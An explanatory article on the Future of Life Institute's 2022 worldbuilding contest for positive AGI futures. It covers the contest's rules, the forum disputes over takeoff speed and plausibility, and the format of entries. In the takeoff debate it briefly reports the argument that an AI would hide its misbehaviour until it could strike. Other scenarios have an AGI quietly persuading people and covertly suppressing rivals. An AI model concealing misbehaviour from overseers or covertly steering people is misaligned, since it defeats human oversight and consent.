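# Worldbuilding contests and prizes for positive AI futures

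## What worldbuilding is and how the 2022 contest began

A worldbuilding contest for positive AI futures awards prizes for detailed accounts of an imagined world in which very capable artificial intelligence (AI) has arrived and life is good. The fullest example ran in the first half of 2022. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US-based non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, offered $100,000 in prizes for accounts of the world in 2045, and 144 teams entered. Each team had to explain, year by year, how the world got there from 2022. Two later competitions took the idea to television and film: a script contest that opened in 2022, and a 2026 prize from XPRIZE, an organisation that runs large prize competitions.

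### A screenwriter's technique

Worldbuilding means constructing a coherent, detailed fictional world, with its history, institutions and technology. Novelists, film-makers and game designers do it to give their stories a setting. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), used Star Wars to explain it in the institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). He distinguished the films from the world they are set in, which has rules: the Force exists, travelling faster than light is easy, and AI is apparently very hard, since the robots are only about as capable as people. Somebody also had to invent the details that fit within those rules, such as the desert planet Tatooine with its own politics, or the shape of a Star Destroyer. Someone who knows the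 rules would be surprised to see something from Star Trek there, and Aguirre thinks this consistency is what makes an invented place feel real. Some people in Hollywood do this work for a living, and some universities teach it.

By 2018 the technique had already left the entertainment business. Gaia Dempsey, an entrepreneur whose consultancy 7th Future helps organisations plan for the long term, described the move in the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018). She traced worldbuilding from J.R.R. Tolkien to online games in which millions of people trade and socialise, and from there to companies, foundations and communities. Her own version has four stages:

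1. The group assembles a shared base of research and expert knowledge.
2. It predicts how the systems in that base will evolve together, and imagines their state at a chosen date.
3. It records that state in linked databases and pictures, so that other people can use it.
4. It tries out policies, products or teaching plans inside the resulting world.

Dempsey's best example was a project in which several dozen members of a Native Alaskan tribe designed a future for their community. The work led to a partnership with MIT that brought a digital fabrication lab onto the reservation. Dempsey had a professional interest in the method, and one success cannot show how often it works, but it does show that a group can build something it first imagined in an invented world.

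FLI wanted to apply the same technique to the whole world. In the 2018 episode, Aguirre was already asking for pictures of the future that were "plausible, and yet aspirational". The Future of Life Institute's *Augmented Intelligence Summit* describes a meeting in California the following March, where FLI tried the exercise with invited experts. The 2022 contest opened it to anyone. Aguirre spoke of "re-tasking" worldbuilding so that people would study the invented world for its own sake instead of using it for a story.

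Aguirre argued for fiction on the grounds that people who start from the present tend to imagine only small changes, whereas a jump to 2045 forces them to accept that much will be different. Fiction also makes them fill in details that an abstract discussion skips. His example was a character who gets into a self-driving car, which raises the questions of who owns the car, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car spies on its passengers. A story about one day in a person's life can hardly avoid such questions, though a report on transport could.

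A complete contest entry is called a worldbuild. The entry by finalist Rebecca Rapple of Portland, Oregon, follows the same pattern as Star Wars. Her main rule is that a single AI, named TAI, has a direct link to nearly every human brain. One of the inventions that follow from this rule is Contribucks, a currency that people earn by doing good for others and that loses value the longer they hold it.

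### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has many competing definitions. Anna Yelizarova, who managed the project at FLI, gave entrants a demanding one: AI at least as good as a human at every task, intellectual or physical. In principle, such AI could do most jobs. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. The usual example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a factory AI that turns all the world's matter into paperclips. The AI does this without malfunctioning, because its objective leaves out everything else that people care about.

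Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming the world, and people disagree sharply about how long it will last. A commenter on the Future of Life Institute's launch post, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, cited an influential definition based on economic growth, under which takeoff is slow if output doubles over some eight-year period before it first doubles over a two-year one. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, which the commenter put at roughly twice the current rate, and doubling in two takes about 41% a year. In a slow takeoff, people live through years of unusual but recognisable growth before the extreme part begins, while in a fast one they get little or no such interval. The distinction matters for the contest because one of the seven ground rules FLI set about the world of 2045, which every entry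 had to accept, was that AGI had existed for at least five years.

FLI also required each world to be plausible, meaning believable and internally consistent, and aspirational, meaning that people would want to live there. Aguirre added that a plausible world should obey the laws of physics and contain only technology that could exist by 2045.

### How a worldbuild differs from a forecast and from a utopia

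On its project page, *Worldbuilding competition*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that the worlds had to be believable but that contestants "were not limited to the most probable scenarios". This set the contest apart from forecasting, which tries to predict what will most probably happen and can be judged against later events. FLI gave contestants this freedom so that entries could be as hopeful as possible and so that it could learn which worlds people find desirable and perhaps how to reach them.

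Aguirre said that nobody will end up living in any of these worlds, because the future is too unpredictable. He compared them to a person's long-term goals. Someone who plans a career or a family rarely gets exactly what they planned, but they usually get closer than someone with no plan. On this view, a worldbuild could be wrong in most of its details and still be useful, but only if it pointed people towards something worth working for and possible to reach, which is why plausibility matters so much.

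FLI chose 2045 with the same thinking in mind. Yelizarova said the date was easy to picture because most people now living could expect to be alive then, while a much later one would let entrants reinvent almost everything. FLI wanted them to keep much of the present and work out how to overcome problems people could already see.

FLI wanted to show futures that are not dystopian, "so people have something to work toward", Yelizarova told the magazine IEEE Spectrum for its article *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022). It did not want perfect societies. "We're not trying to push utopia," she said, and the submitted worlds still had conflicts and struggles. Aguirre noted that dystopias in fiction mostly begin as somebody's attempt at utopia, so readers and authors have learned to expect a catch, which makes even this modest aim awkward for writers. He found it "almost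 liberating" to imagine a good world without irony.

What counts as a good future is a matter of taste. In Rapple's world, TAI is not directly under human control, though people trust her and believe she helps them live better. Some readers will find that appealing and others alarming. Yelizarova said FLI was not promoting any particular future and that even agreeing on one would be "a huge, huge challenge".

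### FLI's four goals

FLI published its reasons for the contest along with the rules. In its launch post, it said that half of its mission is to reduce threats to humanity's survival, the work for which outsiders often call it an existential-risk organisation. The other half is to promote uses of technology that benefit all life on Earth, and the contest came largely from this half. FLI listed four goals.

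The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) first aim for the contest was to get people thinking about the future in more positive terms. FLI reasoned that people can steer a technology somewhere good only if they know where they want it to go, and that they must first imagine plausible futures to know this. It thought far too little effort goes into such imagining because mainstream media dwell on dystopias. Aguirre argued that societies have come to treat technology and markets as forces that carry everyone along, even though people make decisions that have consequences. He also compared the problem to parenting, saying that parents protect a child by picturing every accident that could happen, but will miss the child's opportunities if they picture nothing else. Yelizarova explained that hopeful pictures are scarce because an author can wreck a world without solving any of its problems, while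 a detailed good world needs answers to the hardest of them.

Yelizarova told IEEE Spectrum that she wondered whether dystopian films darken the public's view of the future, and FLI did not base its case for the contest on any measurement of that effect. FLI knew that a few hundred entrants could not shift public opinion by themselves. At the launch, it was still debating how to reach more people, perhaps by working with screenwriters or publishing the short stories.

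The second goal was to find ideas for FLI's own policy work and for projects it might run or fund. Entrants had to say how their world avoided an AI arms race and kept AGI safe, and FLI hoped some answers would be worth investigating and then advocating. FLI had a precedent for this, since several of its policy initiatives had started at the 2019 summit. Yelizarova was thinking especially of new institutions, which she said could become "actual policy efforts we can pursue in the real world". An entry has to be more realistic to meet this goal than to cheer readers up, because a policy team can only use a fictional treaty if real governments might sign it.

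FLI also hoped to find collaborators outside its existing circle. Much of that circle belonged to the extreme-risk community and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. FLI wanted to reach technical and policy people it would not otherwise meet, as well as artists and writers, who were under-represented in its network. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) therefore invited economists, students, film-makers and "Sci-Fi enthusiasts" along with AI researchers. The mix of tasks also encouraged a wider range of people to take part, since few people are equally good at geopolitics and at making a video.

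The last goal, better messaging, has the most developed argument. Warning people was part of FLI's work, but it had come to think that warnings can backfire. When a disaster is described vividly, people can easily imagine it, and they may turn against the technology altogether, however unlikely the disaster is. FLI thought it was not enough to balance a frightening message with a reassuring one about solutions, as communicators often do, because knowing that a danger can be reduced gives people no reason to accept any danger at all. They also need to hear what they stand to gain. FLI found it hard to say what a good future with AGI would contain, because so few people had worked one out, and it hoped the winning worlds would provide those descriptions.

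The argument is right that a risk with no benefit is not worth taking, however small. But it also treats opposition to a technology as a side effect to avoid, which is right only if the risk is worth taking. FLI has not always thought so. Its project page now sits alongside a later FLI project, a Statement on Superintelligence in which a broad coalition opposed unsafe superintelligence. People can see from an attractive picture of 2045 what they might gain from AGI, but they also need some estimate of the danger before they can weigh the two.

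### The calendar and the turnout

The contest opened on 1 January 2022 and closed on Friday 15 April. According to Jones (2022), in *FLI April 2022 Newsletter*, FLI's staff began reviewing the entries that day, before passing the best to a panel of judges. In May FLI named twenty finalists and five honourable mentions and put their worlds online. Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, then asked the public which worlds they found plausible and which aspirational, and promised to share the replies with the judges and the teams.

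FLI had planned to announce the winners on 15 June but missed the date by about two weeks. Jackson Wagner, a finalist, had heard to expect the results in "late June". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge reported its team's second prize on 30 June in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), and FLI announced the winners in a newsletter dated 1 July.

The 144 teams had 352 members from 44 countries, by FLI's count, and about one team in seven reached the final. That was a respectable turnout for a contest that required two decades of invented history, two short stories, a long questionnaire and an original piece of art or music. But the entrants were volunteers willing to spend weeks on a hopeful future with AGI, so their worlds are poor evidence of what the wider public wants.

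FLI followed the contest almost immediately with the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, run with Hollywood, Health & Society and the Writers Guild of America East. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) introduced it as a search for the pilot episode of a television series set in a plausible, positive future. The Future Vision XPRIZE, a film prize, came in 2026. According to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, film-makers had until 15 August to enter, and the winner would receive $2.5 million in production funding to develop a feature film.

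## The ground rules and the dispute over their plausibility

Every team in the 2022 contest had to start from the same seven facts about 2045. A team that found one of them hard to believe still had to write a history that led to it. This is the list from the Future of Life Institute's project page, slightly shortened:

1. The year is 2045.
2. AGI has existed for at least five years.
3. Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world sector by sector.
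4. The US, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
5. India, Africa and South America are rising quickly as major players.
6. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
7. The world is not dystopian, and the future looks bright.

FLI announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers objected that no believable world could fit all seven ground rules.

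### What each rule fixed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set the date at 2045, which gave entrants 23 years of history to fill. Yelizarova said on the institute's podcast that FLI might try a more distant date another time.

AGI had to be at least five years old, so entrants could have it arrive in any year up to 2040. This ruled out worlds without AGI and worlds where AGI was only months old. Yelizarova said FLI had deliberately put AI at the centre of the contest because AI is a large part of FLI's work. On the forum, Aguirre said the aim was a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting".

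The rules required AI to be transforming the world sector by sector, so an entrant could not confine the AGI to a laboratory and describe an economy much like that of 2022. Yelizarova connected this rule with the people FLI hoped to attract. If AI is changing every industry, a teacher or an energy engineer can write about the one they know. The forum's critics read "sector by sector" strictly, as also excluding a world in which AI changes everything at once.

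FLI largely kept the geopolitics of 2022. Aguirre could imagine a single world government, or a world split into many small powers, but he kept the US, the EU and China as the three main centres of power "just to ground ourselves a little bit". The rule also excludes an outcome that one forum critic thought likely, in which whoever builds AGI first dominates everyone else.

India, Africa and South America are gaining on the big three but, in Aguirre's account, are not yet quite as central to world affairs. Entrants therefore could not confine the AI era's growth to today's rich countries or make India the leading power by 2045. Aguirre again explained that he wanted something like the current world wherever AI was not involved.

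The rule against wars and catastrophes covers events on the scale of Aguirre's examples, a nuclear war between the US and Russia or a new pandemic that kills half of humanity. FLI allowed for "ongoing challenges", so smaller troubles remain possible. Aguirre described this choice as both a little conservative and a little positive, since it assumes the world has muddled along and nothing has gone terribly wrong.

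The last rule, against dystopias, repeats FLI's demand for aspirational worlds. Aguirre thought the conservative rules already partly ruled out dystopias, since the present world is "actually pretty okay", at least for a lot of people. That reasoning applies only to the parts of life that AGI does not change.

Aguirre described the general approach on the forum as "varying one thing at a time". FLI hoped to isolate the effects of AGI this way, but AGI is hard to vary by itself. Aguirre told the podcast that productivity would soar and that inventions would come directly from AGI or from people working with it. Such changes would affect wages, armies and elections, which are closely tied to what the other rules hold fixed.

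Aguirre acknowledged "a little bit of tension" between the power of AGI and a world not very different from today's, but he thought resolving it was part of the entrants' job. They had to work out how people had kept control of AGI and why it had not changed the world beyond recognition, including which events and institutions were responsible. On 21 January FLI added a sentence to its launch post making the same point, saying it had chosen the rules to make participants concentrate on how the world might avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives.

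FLI specified the outcome and asked entrants to describe how the world could reach it. That works only if there is a believable way to reach it, which the critics doubted.

### Five years of AGI in a recognisable world

One commenter under the Future of Life Institute's launch post expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and a singularity at about the same time. A singularity is technological change so fast and deep that nobody can predict what follows. On that view, AI could not still be spreading through the economy one sector at a time five years after AGI. The commenter also thought that a single actor would probably hold most of the power by then, and that even a world with several rivals would be far stranger than the one FLI described.

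Somebody asked whether "advancing rapidly" might be a large understatement of a singularity. The commenter thought not, because progress would be very slow soon after a singularity, once AI had more or less finished science and found almost every possible technology. If technology is still advancing rapidly, then, the singularity has not happened yet. The commenter generally liked using fiction to explore the future, but feared that stories set in this world would teach readers wrong assumptions.

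Aguirre replied that a rapid takeoff is not guaranteed and that superintelligence need not bring a singularity. He cited Metaculus, a website that aggregates forecasts, where forecasters then gave a takeoff longer than 60 months a probability of about 20%. They therefore considered FLI's scenario unlikely but not absurd. Another reader thought such forecasts worthless because only fools would tie up a stake for decades, but withdrew the argument when Aguirre pointed out that Metaculus forecasters do not stake anything. The reader also noted that Metaculus was less than ten years old, so nobody could have a track record there on questions that take decades to settle.

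The Metaculus figure is now dated, and some forecasters have since moved towards an earlier AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in a 2026 update that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had criticised the contest on the forum, cut his median estimate of the doubling time for AI task length (the length of task that AI can handle) from 5.5 months to 4. An earlier AGI makes the contest's world harder to explain. If AGI arrives in 2030, an author has to explain why the world stayed recognisable for fifteen years afterwards instead of five.

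Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who worked at DeepMind, agreed that the rules are a problem for anyone confident of a very fast takeoff. He suggested that everyone else could get around the problem because people disagree about what counts as AGI. An entrant can apply the name to the AI that exists, say, seven years before the singularity, so that after five years of AGI the singularity is still two years away.

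A critic posting as Czynski replied that even a slow takeoff would look nothing like this, and that FLI's scenario amounted to "no takeoff at all". Shah answered with a calculation based on the growth-based definition of a slow takeoff. He treated AGI as the AI that exists when growth reaches 9% a year, halfway through the eight-year doubling that comes before the first two-year doubling. If AGI arrives in 2040, the latest date FLI allowed, his reasoning gives the following calendar. The sizes assume steady growth within each doubling.

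| Year | Stage | Size of the world economy (2040 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | The eight-year doubling begins, at about 9% growth a year | 71 |
| 2040 | AGI arrives | 100 |
| 2044 | The eight-year doubling ends and a two-year doubling begins, at about 41% a year | 141 |
| 2045 | The year of the contest | 200 |
| 2046 | The two-year doubling ends | 283 |

In this calendar, still faster growth, such as a doubling in six months, comes only after 2046, and the singularity comes after that. A world can therefore have had AGI for five years by 2045 without a singularity, so the rules do not contradict one another. But 2045 is a stranger year to write about than FLI's list might suggest, because the economy doubles between 2040 and 2045, and more than half of the increase comes in the final year.

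Shah's solution depends on a fairly loose definition of AGI. FLI's launch post did not define the term, but the definition Yelizarova gave entrants was much stricter. An entrant who follows her definition has to explain what holds economic growth to only 9% a year when machines can do everything that people do.

Czynski had two answers to the arithmetic. One was that an eight-year doubling is itself hard to believe once AI has begun to improve AI, because each improvement would speed up the next. The other was that even an eight-year doubling would cause "moderate-to-major disruptions in geopolitics". The table lends some support to the second answer. If the American and Chinese economies were the same size in 2044, and the American one then doubled in two years while the Chinese one kept growing at 9% a year, the American economy would be about 68% larger by 2046. A balance of power would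 probably not last long under those conditions. An entrant can avoid the problem by spreading the gains evenly, perhaps through a treaty or because several countries have equally good AI, but FLI left entrants to explain how that even spread would come about.

People disagreed about whether a gentle takeoff was plausible before the contest began. The doubling test comes from *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is deeply pessimistic about humanity's chances of surviving AGI, responded to the essay live and argued over it with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Shah summarised both sides in January 2022, in the same issue of his Alignment Newsletter that listed the contest.

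Believers in a sudden takeoff point out that a machine with 19 of its 20 parts may do nothing useful until somebody fits the last one, and that a little more nuclear material can turn an inert lump into an explosion. Similarly, they argue that an AI that could hide only 95% of its misbehaviour would behave well until it could hide everything, and would then strike. Believers in a gradual takeoff expect crude versions of useful systems to come before good ones, as happened with Codex, an early coding assistant. They argue that many people will already be working on the problem by the time a good version exists, so each further improvement will be modest.

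Shah thought these ideas were mostly compatible and believed all of them to some degree. One argument for sudden change is that bureaucracy and regulation may keep safe, useful AI out of much of the economy, so that growth barely rises until an AI is powerful enough to ignore the regulations. In that case, the years of 9% growth in Shah's own timeline would never happen, and neither would the period in which FLI set its world.

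Czynski also argued that the rules committed entrants to the views of the economist Robin Hanson, who expects AI to advance in small steps, with many projects borrowing from each other and many AGIs of similar ability existing soon after the first. Czynski thought this implausible because most of the important achievements in machine learning had come from one company, DeepMind. This argument is weaker now, since the models that the AI Futures Project considered in its 2026 update included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from two of DeepMind's competitors. Czynski also objected that Hanson's view leads to a world run by digital copies of human minds, in which AGI would not transform much.

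Czynski advised entrants to break the rules on geopolitics and catastrophes, and probably the one on AI's spread through the economy, to make their worlds plausible. Aguirre disagreed. He did not think that economically transformative AI would lead to a singularity or a catastrophe within five years in every plausible world, and he thought it extremely hard to assign accurate probabilities to the alternatives.

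A world could satisfy FLI's rules without a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo asked whether FLI would accept a world in which AGI already has mature technology and all the real power but follows human wishes. In this scenario, people have asked the AGI to release new inventions slowly, to spare them too much shock. They also want the US, the EU and China to remain important, so the AGI delegates many decisions to them, and later to African and South American governments. To an ordinary citizen, this would look much like the world FLI's rules describe.

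Jackson Wagner, who later became a finalist, thought one of the most plausible ways to meet the conditions was to invent an aligned superintelligence and ask it for 15% growth a year for the next thirty years, along with some quiet persuasion to prevent big wars. That rate is about five times the current world rate by his estimate, and most people would probably experience it as AI transforming the economy sector by sector. Thirty years of such growth would make the world economy about 66 times larger.

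Czynski found it absurd to expect politics to stay the same through that, since ordinary technology already causes political change on such a scale. Rivals were another problem, because even if the first owner of an AGI holds back, the second or third may not. Another commenter replied that a true AGI could stop its rivals without much upheaval and stay in control with very little visible effect. Perhaps it could, but then the balance between the US, the EU and China would last only because one AI kept it in place, which would meet the wording of the rule but lose most of what the rule describes.

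Wagner listed other solutions. In one, AI stops improving at around human level, though he thought it very unlikely to stop at such a convenient point. In another, life keeps getting better until the story ends in 2045, but the world has an unaligned AI and is heading for disaster by 2050. He thought this quite likely in reality, but expected judges to mark it down as contrary to the spirit of the contest. FLI's wording does not exclude it, since the future could still look bright to people in 2045.

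One commenter who planned to enter thought the five years without a singularity were "kind of trivial" to explain, despite sharing Yudkowsky's view that AGI would emerge abruptly and be very difficult to align.

### The "easy mode" objection

In comments on the Future of Life Institute's post, Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, worried about how authors would reach good futures, though he did not mind that the institute wanted them. Whether AGI turns out well depends partly on facts that nobody can do much about. He mentioned the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment and the chance of "warning shots", which are AI accidents bad enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. Authors who need a happy ending will be tempted to choose the most helpful value for each of these instead of the most probable one, which Kokotajlo called "easy mode".

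He compared it to preparing for COVID in January 2020 by asking people for stories in which very few die and the economy hardly suffers. Writers would invent a virus less infectious and less deadly than the real one. In their stories, masks and vaccines would work better and more people would comply with lockdowns. A government that planned from these stories might impose a lockdown harsh enough to do economic and psychological damage but too mild to control the virus, because nothing harsher was needed in the stories.

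Readers can discount a story for being too cheerful much more easily than they can notice that its safety plan works only because alignment happened to be easy, especially if the author never mentions this. Such a plan would fail if alignment were hard, however well it was carried out. Kokotajlo's objection is therefore most damaging to FLI's hope of using the entries for policy.

Luck and choice are harder to separate than his analogy suggests. Nobody could decide how deadly the virus was, but a government can influence compliance with lockdowns, which was also on his list. The speed of takeoff also depends on both. Researchers cannot choose how much a discovery will accelerate AI, but governments could agree to limit the computing power that companies use for it. An author can fairly slow takeoff this way if the story explains why the governments agreed.

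FLI also made one of these choices itself by requiring five years of AGI in a recognisable world. This requirement excluded the fastest takeoffs unless an entrant could explain why a very powerful AI held back. The rules therefore let a team assume gradual progress without considering how sudden progress would affect the institutions it imagined.

Kokotajlo wanted FLI to explain the problem to contestants and ask them to describe a realistic future first, then a series of actions that steer it towards a good outcome. The actions could be very difficult, because people can still work towards a difficult goal. He suggested that FLI could also announce that judges would be harsh on entries with convenient background facts. He thought it even more important to warn anyone who planned to learn from the results, since a person inspired by a winning world might spend years trying to bring it about.

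Aguirre agreed completely that the interesting futures are those that turn out well "due to agency rather than luck". He added that any good outcome would probably also need some luck, but that there was less to gain from focusing on it. He promised that FLI would consider adjusting the rules to emphasise agency. The project page still lists the original seven rules, none of which deals with background facts.

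Wagner could check the prediction a few months later. He recommended his favourites to forum readers in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, and returned to the launch thread to report on the finalists as a group. There he began with his own entry, which relied on new institutions such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He had made their adoption look effortless and inevitable, though he considered it a long shot that would take a lot of hard work by many people. He hoped the story would inspire some of that work, which he felt made up for its lack of realism.

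Wagner was surprised by how gloomy the other finalists were, with many of their stories full of giant corporations and climate crisis. But they were not gloomy about alignment, and he thought many contestants did not even realise it was a frightening and difficult problem. Their worlds were therefore too optimistic by default about alignment, which was the forum's greatest worry.

This is one finalist's impression of his competitors, and he shared the forum's concerns about AI. Still, it supports Kokotajlo's prediction about the difficulty of alignment, the variable that mattered most to him, even if the cause was different. Kokotajlo had expected authors to choose an easy alignment problem because they needed a happy ending, whereas Wagner saw authors who did not know that there was a hard one. Such authors would have gained the most from the explanation that Kokotajlo proposed. A list of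 facts about 2045 cannot replace that explanation, because it specifies an outcome without specifying how much luck it took to get there. Guidance to entrants has to address this, or judges have to know enough about alignment to spot an easy setting.

### Is a familiar future propaganda?

Czynski's angriest charge was that the contest was dishonest. It drew on Yudkowsky's essay *Eutopia is Scary*, which uses "eutopia" to mean a truly good future. In Czynski's version of the argument, any such future would be so unlike the present that it would frighten people today. A future that looks normal is therefore the least realistic kind, and FLI's rules required every entry to look normal. If FLI used these worlds in its messaging, it would be lying to the public. Worse, it might come to believe them and choose its projects accordingly.

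Wagner replied that FLI had asked about 2045, not the final state of civilisation. Even if people solve alignment, they would probably ask AGI to take them towards eutopia slowly, so that they could enjoy the improvements and get used to them. A depiction of the world halfway there could therefore be fairly familiar without being false.

He also thought there must be an honest way to make a good future sound good. Otherwise the people who know about it can only keep quiet, invent something pleasant, or describe it so frighteningly that everyone refuses to go. He compared the task to explaining infinity, where the stars in the sky are a better example than the apples in a bucket, although neither is right. Someone could horrify America's founders, and give them the wrong idea, by telling them truthfully that their descendants sit in front of machines all day and eat packaged food from factories.

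Czynski was unmoved. He argued that nothing guarantees that a life that is good for very different minds will sound appealing in present-day language, and that "inventing something pleasant" described the contest precisely. Kokotajlo partly agreed. He wrote that he would have supported the contest enthusiastically without the constraints, but asked whether it wasn't propaganda if they were artificial and unrealistic.

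In his answer, Wagner accepted that a good outcome fitting all of FLI's details was unlikely, but he thought any good outcome from AGI was unlikely. If the chance of catastrophe is 70% and the chance of something positive is 30%, he argued, nobody would call it dishonest to write about the 30%. He did worry that a story with a 0.001% chance of coming true can make readers think it much more likely than it is. His example was a communist revolution in the United States in which hardly anyone gets hurt and central planning finally works better than capitalism.

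But even a very unlikely story can describe a goal. Wagner pointed to ambitious technology companies, whose business plans once read like science fiction. One such plan was to build the first private orbital rocket, pay for a much larger one by carrying cargo for NASA, and eventually use the profits from a satellite internet service to colonise Mars. He would even look more kindly on the communist story if its author tried to find the most peaceful path to a government that could work. He thought FLI had chosen a destination most people would be happy with and left entrants to find out whether any plausible path led there.

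This persuaded Kokotajlo, who wrote that the two of them were now "basically on the same page". Aguirre, who said he did speak for FLI "at least somewhat", also agreed with most of it. He added that the contest was only the first step in a bigger programme that would include other sets of constraints.

The defence is good, but it concedes part of the objection. Wagner wrote that FLI was not trying to choose something plausible, whereas FLI told entrants that their worlds had to be "very much plausible". Both can be true if the future described is unlikely but the path to it is believable. The comparison with a rocket company is also flattering, because that company's early plans worked and plenty of equally detailed ones did not. Investors in such a company know that they are making a bet, while someone who reads a cheerful story about 2045 may have no idea how likely it is. FLI could have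 met much of Czynski's objection by asking each team to estimate how likely its world was, but it did not require this.

Wagner also worried that FLI might be unwilling to publish the most plausible path to a peaceful 2045. He gave the example of a secret group of geniuses at DeepMind running the world, which someone who expects a fast takeoff might find more believable than the US, China and the EU coming together to govern AI for everyone. If entrants suspected that only a respectable scenario could win, they would write one, even if they thought it less likely to work. The ground rules could not prevent this, because it depended on which worlds the judges were willing to reward.

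## What teams submitted and how entries were judged and paid

An entry to the 2022 contest consisted of a timeline, two short stories, a set of written answers and a piece of art, music or video. FLI limited the length of nearly everything. A team that used its whole allowance wrote about 5,750 words of stories and answers, plus the timeline. Teams had to satisfy the seven ground rules and persuade the judges that their world was believable and worth living in.

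### The timeline

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for at least two events and one data point for each of the 24 years from 2022 to 2045, so a complete timeline had at least 72 items. On FLI's podcast, Yelizarova explained that an event is something that happens, such as countries reaching an agreement or founding an institution, while a data point is a number, such as a change in GDP or life expectancy. FLI accepted timelines with gaps, but it put any that covered fewer than 23 years at a disadvantage and disqualified any that covered fewer than ten.

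An author who has to fill every year between 2022 and the finished world must choose the year AGI arrives and say what governments and companies were doing just before and just after. If AGI arrives in 2035 and the treaty that controls it comes in 2039, readers will want to know what kept people safe for the four years in between.

In the data points, the author commits to the sizes of changes as well as their dates. FLI's example was "GDP rises by 25%". If the world economy grew that much in a single year, growth would be well above the 9% a year that marks the early part of a slow takeoff, but below the 41% that comes later. A reader can therefore use one number to judge how far the takeoff has gone.

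FLI let teams choose a different quantity for each year of their timeline. A team could give economic growth for 2030, life expectancy for 2031 and the price of solar power for 2032 without ever repeating a measure, so readers could not follow a trend or spot inconsistent figures. Asking for the same two or three numbers every year would have made the timelines much easier to check, though duller to write.

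### Two days in 2045

Each story had to follow one person through a day in 2045, anywhere in the world, in 750 to 1,000 words. A team could write about the same person twice or choose two different people.

That choice determines whose life the reader sees. Namgyal and Hanschke, in *AI Worldbuilding Contest*, recalled that their five-person team, which won a third prize, spent a long time on the question "For whom will the future be hopeful in 2045?" before imagining any particular world. In one early exercise, each member wrote about a day in their own life in 2045. This makes it harder to be vague about the future, because the writers have to picture themselves in it at the age they will be.

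A story of this length has little room for background, so characters have to use the world's inventions instead of lecturing about them. Some authors explained them anyway. A three-person team from Nairobi, one of two finalists featured in IEEE Spectrum's *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*, had an AGI character describe how people copied the structure of the human brain and then raised the result like a child.

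Two stories can show only a few of the billions of people in a world, and the author chooses which ones. Almost any society looks pleasant if both stories follow comfortable citizens. Several of FLI's written questions made this kind of selection harder.

### The fourteen questions

FLI listed fourteen prompts in its launch post. This table groups them by subject.

| Subject | What FLI asked |
|---|---|
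| AI safety and control | How has AGI stayed safe and under control? How did the world avoid AI arms races and wars? How have countries changed the way they govern new technologies? |
| Distribution of power | Is one AI system far more powerful than the rest, or are there several, or many, of similar ability? Who makes national decisions in the US, the EU and China, and how has AI changed that? |
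| Wealth and health | Is wealth more or less equal than in 2022, and by how much? How long do the richest 1% and the poorest 20% live? |
| Rights | Which human rights does the US respect more than in 2022, and which less? What about a second country of the team's choice? |
| Institutions and technology | Which new social institution has been important? Which new technology other than AI? What major problem has AI solved? How has AI transformed one sector, such as education or transport? |
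| Fulfilment | What is a notable trend in the way people find fulfilment? |

Namgyal and Hanschke counted thirteen questions, as did The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future and whose entry reached the final. The entry form may have merged two of the fourteen questions, perhaps those on rights.

In the safety question, FLI reminded authors that in their world "humans are still alive" and asked how AGI had remained safe "at least so far", so a team could describe safety that was still provisional. The answer had to be shorter than 250 words, which is enough to name a technique or an institution but hardly enough to show why it works. Only the question about national decisions in the US, the EU and China had a longer limit. It allowed 500 words, twice as many as the safety question, to cover all three governments.

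None of the questions asked how difficult alignment had turned out to be, or what the world would have done had it been harder. This allowed what Kokotajlo called "easy mode", since an author could write that researchers solved the problem and use the word limit to describe how they organised themselves. At least one finalist wanted more space for doubts and, in a comment under Wagner's list of finalists, pointed readers to a separate appendix that examined the entry's proposals "in brighter and harsher light".

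A team's answer about how many powerful AI systems exist affects several of its other answers. If a single system dominates, the team can easily explain why there was no arms race, but will find it hard to explain why the US, the EU and China are still in balance. The reverse is true if there are many systems of similar ability.

To measure wealth inequality, FLI asked teams for the change in the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Teams could use national or international figures, which can move in opposite directions. The ground rules have India, Africa and South America rising quickly, which should narrow the gap between countries, but the owners of AI companies might still become much richer than everyone else in their own countries. A team could truthfully report that the world had become more equal without mentioning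 inequality within countries. Inequality is harder to leave out of the life expectancy answer because that question covers both the poorest fifth and the richest 1%.

FLI asked teams which rights in the UN's declaration of human rights had fared better in their world and which had fared worse, so even teams imagining a hopeful world had to look for something people had lost. FLI also asked about a second country, which made it hard to write about a future that was good only for Americans.

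Only one question is about fulfilment, but it follows directly from FLI's definition of AGI. If machines can do most jobs, entrants have to explain what people will do with their days instead.

### Making the parts agree

FLI told teams that the four parts should fit together. For example, a story might mention an institution from one of the answers or show how a new technology works in practice.

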